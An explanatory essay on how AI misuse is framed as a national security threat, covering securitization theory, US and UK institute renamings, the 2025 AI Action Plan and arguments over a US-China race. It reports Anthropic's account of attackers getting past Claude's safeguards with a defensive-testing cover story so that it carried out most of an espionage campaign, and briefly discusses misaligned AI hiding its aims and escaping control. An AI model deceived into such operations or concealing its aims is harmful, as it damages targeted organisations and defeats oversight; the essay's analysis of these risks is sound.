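# Treating AI misuse as a national security threat, and its effect on the international AI race

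## What it means to treat AI misuse as a security threat

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account misuses AI, and so does a government that uses a language model to plan an attack on another country's power grid. Governments and the companies that build the most capable systems often describe the more serious cases as threats to national security. Some of them argue that their country should therefore develop AI faster than its rivals, restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and use AI in its armed forces.

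Critics of this language worry that it could lead the United States and China to speed up AI development for fear of each other. Developers in both countries may then test less, and may end up with AI systems that act against their intentions. But a government that fears misuse may instead delay a dangerous model, guard it better against theft, or discover that its rival has the same fear and is willing to talk. Judging between these outcomes requires some terms, most of them from international relations.

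### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, their term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later version of the definition, in which a political community comes "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object". The referent object is whatever is supposed to need protection, usually a nation.

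Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a hostile state will soon use AI to black out the national grid, and asks for the power to block chip exports without the usual consultation. In securitization theory, the minister is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, the blackout is the existential threat, parliament is the audience, and the power to skip consultation is the exceptional measure. *Securitisation Theory*, E-IR's introduction for students, traces a similar pattern in British and French speeches about the Islamic State group, in which speakers describe a mortal danger, say the time for waiting is over, and offer a way out.

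If parliament says no, the minister's attempt has failed and is only a "securitizing move". The audience's role is central to the theory but is also its least developed part. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, the 1998 book requires only that the claim resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate, and later scholars have struggled to say how to measure that. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but still won the vote in Parliament.

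The same could happen with AI, where much of the policy passes through small expert audiences. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) speculates that people will resist abstract warnings about the commercial AI they use every day, because they can check those warnings against their own experience, but will more readily accept warnings about advanced systems that nobody has used. The paper cites American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a case where the securitizing move succeeded.

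*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that securitizing an issue implies only that someone has persuasively portrayed it as a danger to a state's survival, not that the danger is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons were not there. The threat can also be real. Scholars who describe Europe's response to the Islamic State group as securitization do not deny, as E-IR points out, that the group carried out attacks. Calling AI misuse a securitized issue therefore leaves open how dangerous it is. The term often implies disapproval, since Wæver has said he prefers a return to normal politics and many of his successors regard securitization as bad for democracy. That disapproval is a value judgement, not evidence about whether security language makes AI less safe.

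The referent object can also be larger than a state. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases where speakers present a danger to something bigger, such as humanity, and group smaller security claims under it. A clear AI example is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Claims on this scale are harder to establish, because a speaker for humanity has trouble finding an audience, whereas states and similar groups can easily cast each other as threats. The political scientist Nathan Sears argues that great-power rivalry also caused earlier attempts to fail.

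### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), a paper on climate change, distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A speaker who frames AI danger as a threat describes it as the act of a hostile party and calls for urgent, exceptional measures. Framing it as a risk means describing a condition to be managed through precaution and regulation, without naming an enemy. Without either framing, AI danger is an ordinary political issue that involves trade-offs, as education and transport do.

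Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) applied this distinction to policy in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells extended it to AI. The first three rows of the table summarize their version. The last row applies it to an invented case, a model that gives useful laboratory advice on dangerous pathogens.

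| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | An enemy about to do direct harm | Conditions that could lead to harm | A governable issue with costs and benefits |
| The aim | Defence against the enemy | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |
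| The pathogen model | "Our adversaries will build weapons with this." Officials classify the work, cut off foreign access and fund a crash programme to stay ahead. | "Models like this make an attack easier for anyone." Regulators require tests before release, and suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. | "This helps vaccine research and carries some hazards." Lawmakers set reporting duties like those for drug makers. |

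The model is the same in every column of the table, but the policies that seem reasonable differ. The entry that bears directly on racing is the safety margin, which is the time, testing and restraint that a developer keeps in reserve before training or releasing a system. Risk framing justifies such margins, but a developer hurrying to compete is tempted to cut them.

Scholars disagree about how separate risk politics and securitization are. Corry holds that they are distinct, while Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place risk politics partway along a scale from normal policymaking to full emergency treatment. Real texts mix the two framings, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found when they coded American documents on AI. The Center for AI Safety's statement is also hard to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat framing because of its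 language about extinction and urgency, but it doesn't identify a hostile party.

Risk framing also has drawbacks. In the four European cities that Barquet and colleagues studied, technical experts took over climate adaptation under this framing, and it became less political and felt less urgent. That could be a serious problem if AI danger arrives fast. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still recommend risk framing for AI because they think it is better suited to cooperation between states. Their evidence is a reading of twenty-five texts, which can show how people talk but not what effects that talk has.

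### Misuse and misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for handling very capable AI, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI. An obedient system can therefore be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a misuser's effective capability as a function of the person's own capability, the AI's capability and the person's outside access, for example to tools or information. The function is not quantified, but it explains why the same model may add very different amounts to what a lone amateur and a state laboratory can do.

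The remedies for misuse and misalignment differ but overlap. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and protecting the model from theft. Against misalignment, they rely first on better oversight during training, with help from AI systems because people alone would struggle to supervise a model more capable than themselves. As a second line of defence, they again propose monitoring and access control, but treat the AI itself as an untrusted insider. A government or company that spends money on these controls out of fear of misuse may therefore gain some protection against misalignment too.

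In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to humans at virtually every cognitive task, must be fairly well aligned before anyone can misuse it catastrophically, since an operator who cannot control the system cannot carry out a plan with it. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier. In their view, this trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse varies with technique and circumstance, and some methods might avoid it.

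A government that fears conquest by a rival's AGI assumes that the rival will be able to control it. If the rival rushes and fails to control it, the AGI will endanger the rival's own population too, and a faster programme at home does little to prevent this.

### Whose AI, and in whose hands

"Misuse by adversaries" covers several situations, and they call for different policies.

Non-state misuse is misuse by criminals, terrorists or other private actors. Racing doesn't take any capabilities away from them and may give them more, because every more capable model is another system to trick or steal. The best argument for speed against this kind of misuse is that AI can find and patch flaws in critical software before attackers exploit them, which Shah and colleagues include among their measures. But that argument supports getting good tools to defenders early, which does not require beating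 another country.

Rival-state misuse can involve AI that the rival has bought, copied or stolen. A foreign ministry might pay for access under a false name, train its own model to imitate the answers of a better one, or steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Here racing partly defeats itself, since some of each advance leaks to the rival. The natural responses are tighter security, checks on customers and restrictions on access. (A developer far enough ahead might hope that any stolen copy will soon be out of date. That works only if the thief is slow.)

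A rival state may also use AI that its own laboratories built. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent, so this case falls outside their definition because the developer may be working for the army. Safeguards on an American model do not restrain a Chinese one, or the reverse. The remaining options are to build faster, deny the rival chips and other inputs, strengthen defences or negotiate. This is the only case that gives a direct reason to race, and the reason holds only if being ahead brings real protection and the rival would not slow down in return for a slowdown at home.

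A speaker who begins with terrorists and ends with outpacing China has therefore changed the subject. The change is easy to miss because the policies differ so much in whom they protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare three such policies. If a state makes its developers limit what models can do in biology, other countries become safer too, whatever the state's motive. If Washington makes companies guard their model weights against China, it does so to compete, but the measure also keeps the weights from terrorists. When states militarize AI, national advantage and common safety diverge. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how speakers frame the threat and which measures follow. Their argument relies on plausible cases and a parallel with biological weapons, and it still needs testing against what states do.

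### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. Each sees the other's capabilities more clearly than its intentions, so it prepares for the worse possibility. That confirms the other's fear, and both may end up less secure than if neither had acted. AI lends itself to this because its defensive and offensive uses look so similar. An AI model that finds software flaws can help people patch them or exploit them, and a new data centre reveals little about which of these it will support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, describes a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the logic of patent races, where moving first brings an advantage and nobody knows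 how close the others are. The combination is worse than either part because fear of attack and hope of a prize both encourage speed.

### The claimed causal chain

Put together, these concepts give the critics' case a definite form. It has five links.

1. Threat framing. Officials and companies describe AI misuse as the act of a hostile party. The chain may fail here at once if the intended audience rejects the description, or hears it as a case for safeguards.
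2. Support for racing and controls. Those who accept the description back a national race, export controls and military adoption. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that security framing turns policy choices into "binary questions of national survival" and makes regulation very hard to defend. But governments might have chosen the same policies for commercial reasons, in which case the framing only decorates them.
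3. The rival's response. The other government reads these policies as hostile and speeds up. It might instead lack the chips to do so, have been going at full speed already, or prefer to negotiate.
4. Smaller safety margins. Under pressure from race dynamics, each developer's fear that others might get there first, laboratories cut testing and delay. Yet fear of theft or sabotage may also lead them to add controls, and a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to wait.
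5. Higher misalignment risk. With less testing and restraint, a system with unintended aims is more likely to slip through. How much more likely depends on whether the lost time would have gone into work that catches such systems.

The chain holds only if every step does, so moderate doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each of the four steps between links had an independent 70% chance of holding, the full chain would hold about 24% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are surely not independent, since a government alarmed enough to race would probably also tolerate less thorough testing.

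## How misuse became part of national security language

American officials were describing AI misuse as a national security threat years before ChatGPT. An early example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019). Congress had set up the Commission through its annual defence act, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners feared that both "strategic competitors and non-state actors" would use AI against Americans to threaten critical infrastructure, spread disinformation or wage war.

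The commissioners concluded from this that the United States could not protect Americans unless it led in applying AI, and they called its adoption for national security "an urgent imperative". So the first two links of the critics' chain, threat framing and support for a national race, already appeared together in 2019. But the commissioners also wanted protective measures to respect free inquiry, and they thought security officials and AI ethicists had a common interest in reliable systems. They concentrated on narrow AI and set AGI aside for the near term, which gave them less reason to consider an AI that escapes its operators' control.

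### Measuring the language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for this kind of language in a wider sample. Their twenty-five American texts came from government bodies, technical organizations, independent experts, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages in each text with codes such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took their first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading, for a total of thirty. They then used software to count how often each code occurred and identify which codes occurred together.

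Across the corpus, they coded "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, roughly as the distinction between risk framing and threat framing would predict. "Militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times and with "risk" 27 times, but "risk" is over four times as common in the corpus as "adversary". Terrorism hardly featured. Its largest overlap with any of the main codes was 7, with "security", compared with 25 for "adversary". Private attackers therefore seem to have played a small part in these texts, although "adversary" may cover some of them.

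The two official documents that contrast most sharply are the Commission's report and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" makes up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" makes up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Biden's order does refer to national security dangers, including biotechnology and cyberattacks, but treats them as something for agencies to manage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the difference mainly by the job of each institution. Defence and security bodies look for enemies, while the Biden White House had to consider a whole range of public policy. Two of the twenty-five texts contained no security framing, including a 2024 speech on AI and sustainable development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

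Some of this contrast may come from subject matter and genre. The highest reported score for "militarization", 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, whose job is to brief members of Congress. Any paper about military AI will score high, however calmly it is written. An executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies, so a high score for "regulation" isn't surprising.

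Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest that the framing depends on who is president, since most of the threat-framed documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-framed ones from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI has a section on protecting the country's advantage, but his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies mostly discusses security in terms of indirect consequences, which is closer to risk framing.

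The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence may fit this second explanation less well than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assumed. They cite the interim report of November 2019, but they count 696 mentions of China in the document they coded. The interim report has only 96 pages, including 27 pages of references, so it would need an average of more than seven mentions per page. Its first nine pages contain about six in total. The Commission's *Final report* (2021) has 751 pages, which makes a count of 696 far more plausible, so they probably coded that report instead. If so, their percentages describe a document from the year Trump left office, and the institutional explanation looks somewhat stronger than the presidential one.

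Outside government, most of the technical texts present AI as a danger to humanity. The clearest cases are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. The statements call for international governance and name no enemy. An exception is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants to protect the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China. Project 2025, an agenda that conservative think tanks drew up for a future administration, also calls for ending American help for China's AI.

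These results show that threat framing was common in American security institutions and less common elsewhere in the government. The results can't show what share of all official talk about AI concerns security, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They coded the documents themselves and report no check on whether another reader would have assigned the same codes. They also did not test whether a document's wording affected later policy, and they included no British texts.

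The study's corpus ends in 2024. In 2025 Trump returned to office and rescinded Biden's executive order, the study's main official example of risk framing. That same year, the British and American governments renamed the bodies they had created to test advanced AI.

### From safety to security in London and Washington

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety. The technology news site eWeek later reported that the institute's stated goal was to "explore all the risks". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The main account of the change is a UK government press release from that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

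On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would remain inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
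|---|---|---|
| Gained | A criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, whose topics include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. A partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. | Assessments of adversaries' AI, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Tracking of international AI competition. Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. |
| Lost | Any focus on bias or freedom of speech. | The word "safety", and the broad aim of defining risks inherent in AI. Risk evaluations now focus on "demonstrable" risks. |
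| Kept | Research on how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. | Guidance, testing and evaluation, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. |
| Loss of control | Kept: Kyle told Parliament that risks may come "from the models themselves". | Absent from the list of tasks in Lutnick's statement. |

Kyle's language in Munich comes close to a textbook securitizing move. He wanted to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which named both a hostile party and a referent object. But he proposed research and testing, which belong to risk framing. He also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, Britain changed the description of the institute more than its work, and threat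 language does not always lead to exceptional measures.

The only dangers the press release lists are forms of misuse. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited a further warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that AI models might cause harm without any malicious user if people stop directing them. Kyle called the institute "critical" to dealing with this loss of control, which stayed in its remit. The statement also commits the institute to testing models from any country and sharing the research with allies. On the same day, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by citing the familiar misuse risks of weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

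The case for precaution also rested partly on economic growth, a reason that applies even without an enemy. Kyle told Parliament that Britain could not build a successful AI industry unless it reduced the risks, according to the House of Lords version, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Some critics expected the new partners to change the institute's purpose. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the link with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and intelligence. It added that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. The British government described the partnership as a way to assess risks, and its announcement gives the institute no military development role, so the AI Now Institute's concern is a prediction about what the British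 institute will become.

Lutnick used security language differently. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In his view, officials had used security to slow companies down, which is the reverse of what the critics' chain assumes. He still applied security language to foreign technology, and asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems.

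That phrase could equally describe a misaligned AI that hides its aims from its developers. Methods for finding a backdoor planted by a foreign programmer may also help find unintended aims in an American model. The U.S. Department of Commerce gives CAISI the general task of identifying vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. Whether CAISI's staff look for misalignment as part of that task depends on what they count as a demonstrable risk.

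American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The testing work supports MacKenzie, since the centre still develops guidance and evaluates safety measures, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Carvao's reading fits the added tasks better, because tracking the AI competition and resisting foreign regulation help the United States to compete.

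### Adversaries in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its main AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. The government's summary of the plan begins with a race for "global dominance", but misuse comes up mainly in the last part, on diplomacy and security. That part says the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because the United States leads in AI, the plan says, the risks in American models are likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

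This gives officials a reason to test American models even if they trust American developers. A dangerous skill in a domestic model is an early sign of what a rival may be able to do. The plan therefore puts CAISI in charge of national security evaluations, in partnership with the companies, but does not propose a power to hold back a model that fails. Knowing that an American model can help design a weapon might persuade officials to delay it, but if they expect a rival to have the same capability soon, they might also conclude that they need to move quickly.

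On biology, the plan refers to "malicious actors" without naming a country, and its measures are precautions against non-state misuse. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both the sequences ordered and the customers. This requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The plan also calls for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for allies to adopt similar rules.

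To deny AI technology to rival states, the plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips and for helping American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. For deepfakes, it proposes standards of evidence in court. The plan thus applies threat framing, risk framing and ordinary politics to different problems. Its biological measures are aimed at dangerous customers and its chip controls at foreign states, which does not fit the suspicion, sometimes held by critics of security language, that officials use terrorists to justify a contest with China.

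Fear of misuse also shapes the plan only up to a point. The plan calls for the United States to have leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because such models have "geostrategic value" if the world adopts them. Terrorists and rival governments can download them too, and a developer can't withdraw a model that others have already copied. The plan leaves the decision about release to developers and asks the government to create a supportive environment for open models. If misuse had been the administration's first concern, the plan would presumably have said more about these risks. Here the wish to lead seems to have outweighed the fear of how adversaries might use American technology.

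The plan does support research that bears on misalignment. It says that the inner workings of advanced AI are "poorly understood", and that this makes the technology hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would study interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), AI control systems and resistance to hostile inputs. Its stated purpose is to make AI usable by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, not to prevent an AI from escaping human control. The findings could still help with both, and a military customer that demands predictable systems may pay for safety research that a commercial customer would not.

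### Company reports of state-linked misuse

Governments usually cannot see what people do with a private company's model, so they depend on the company for evidence. The most prominent example is *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said that in mid-September 2025 it had detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

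The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by leading it to treat the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

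Both renamings and the Action Plan came before Anthropic's report, so it can't have caused them. The report added a concrete case with a named state, whereas officials had mostly spoken of what adversaries might do. Anthropic's technical authority should also make an audience more willing to accept the description. The company has its own interests here. For example, the British announcement of the AI Security Institute included an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

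The case does not clearly support racing. The attackers misused an American model through deception, so the most direct remedies are customer checks, better monitoring, and safeguards that a cover story cannot defeat. Denying China chips would not have stopped people who were using Claude, and a more capable Claude might have served them better. An official who uses the incident to argue for chip controls or a faster national programme needs a further premise, such as that China will soon run similar attacks with its own models. Anthropic had taken a more balanced view of the technology before the report, arguing that AI models were now useful in cyber operations "both for good and for ill", based on tests in which their cyber capabilities had doubled in six months.

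Less than ten months later, Anthropic published a much broader report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under it, against one for the espionage report. The earlier report dealt with a single operation, so the difference does not show that misuse grew 37-fold. The labels are only code names, and readers cannot tell from them which groups work for governments and which for profit. That matters for policy because the argument from rivalry would be stronger if most of the groups were foreign intelligence services than if they were fraudsters and extortionists, whom Beijing may want to stop as much as Washington does.

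## From fear of adversaries to the case for racing

A government that responds to foreign misuse of AI with a faster national programme, and loosens safety rules for its sake, needs several further claims. The strongest version of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rival state, in practice China, would misuse advanced AI to dominate other countries.
2. Whichever country leads in AI can prevent or deter this.
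3. Faster development secures the lead.
4. Safeguards, such as compulsory testing before release, cost speed.
5. The security gained from extra speed outweighs the security lost with the safeguards.

Conclusion: safeguards should yield to speed.

Advocates often leave premise 5 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Someone who accepts the first four premises can still want the safeguards if they think an AI that escapes control would be about as bad as a Chinese victory.

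### Who holds which premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for the first three premises in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would let a dictator conquer other countries and rule at home through robot police that never rebel. He admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but he relies on their record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and threats against Taiwan, and on how little could restrain them if they held such power.

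Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead protects the country that holds it. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. He expects automated research to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, for example through sensors that find submarines and tiny drones that sabotage missiles.

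However, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race for a lead early partly to leave room for safeguards later. With a lead, it could slow down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months, or move computing power from building stronger AI to making it safe. He thinks nobody could do either in a close race.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission's recommendation is about speed and does not mention safeguards.

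Vice President JD Vance combined the first and fourth premises in a speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, surveillance and propaganda. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

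President Trump comes closest to the full conclusion. In September 2026 he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm US security* (2026), an opinion article in Business Standard by a scholar of international relations. Earlier that year Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On Bessent's view, premise 5 involves hardly any trade-off, because American leadership is what makes AI safe.

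### Does speed secure a lead?

Abiri calls the conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation is costly, and that racing brings a net gain in security. He disputes all three, which correspond to premises 3, 4 and 5.

On the first, he argues that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. The price of running AI models fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so latecomers soon get the same capabilities for far less money than the pioneers spent. Researchers change employers and countries, many developers publish their models, and hackers steal some of the rest. By early 2025, Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on several public tests, even though American companies had far more money and chips.

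Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment cited by Business Standard, compares this to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who slows down if the boat does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it.

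The best reply is that a lead may not need to last. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, they could go from roughly human-level to much stronger within a few months, so even a lead that short might be enough. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. So they disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will become militarily decisive. Chatbot scores from 2024 are not enough to resolve that, and public scores also exclude unreleased systems.

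Another reply is that a country can stop the leaks. Aschenbrenner thinks American laboratories are so badly guarded that China can take their best ideas almost at will, and he wants the government to lock them down. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with over 100 specialists, also found severe weaknesses and recommended fixing them with or without a national project. But locking down a laboratory is itself a safeguard that may slow the staff. It is also of limited use against distillation, because companies sell access to their models' answers. As Katzke and Futerman point out, secrecy was imperfect even at the Manhattan Project, from which the Soviet Union obtained key information.

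### What do safeguards cost?

Abiri gives several examples of regulation that coincided with faster progress. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, a scheme that cut the average time to authorization by 40% compared with the usual process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. IBM reported that common standards for tracking data more than halved the time it needed to clear data for use in AI.

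I think these cases show less than Abiri wants.

 

They mostly compare an efficient regulator with a slow one, but a drug still reaches patients later with a ten-month review than with none. In Abiri's own Chinese example, Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished a security assessment. The case shows, as Abiri argues, that China is not a lawless competitor, but it also shows a safeguard delaying a developer.

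Some safeguards slow an AI developer more than others. Screening orders for synthetic DNA takes none of the developer's time, and guarding a model against theft may preserve its lead. But a laboratory that stops training for three months to find out why a model is behaving strangely loses three months, however well officials design the rules. Premise 4 is therefore weak as an objection to regulation in general, but strong where safety requires extra time.

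For premise 5 to hold, the time must be worth more to national security than the caution. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure at every stage, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through biological weapons, and eventually through uncontrolled AGI. For the opposing view, he cites the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to attack. Organski's point applies best once the imbalance exists, because while one country is still building its advantage, the other may see its last chance to act.

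### A race that could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman develop this worry by supposing, as the racers do, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They find that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

The first risk is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there is no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but the data centres and power supplies would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.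 Better security doesn't remove the problem, because if China can't steal the technology, it has more reason to attack the project.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the assumptions behind racing are true. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. It would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since otherwise other countries could keep up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

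The third danger is that a race to save democracy from China might end democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup more easily.

Even if all this is true, the race could still be unavoidable if it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both suffer. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

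| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that China will. (If that chance is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 1/9.) If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one in two. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all, and a government confident that it could control superintelligence might well rank the outcomes that way.

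Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where building superintelligence is rational despite the danger. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad. Building is then the smaller risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the choice, so the decision depends largely on whether such an agreement could work.

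Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty could not hold, because a side that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could check compliance, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference seems doubtful at the moment, because companies build their most capable models for ordinary customers. Their argument also doesn't apply to people who want a general technological lead over China without racing to build superintelligence, a view that Katzke and Futerman say was still dominant in American politics in 2024.

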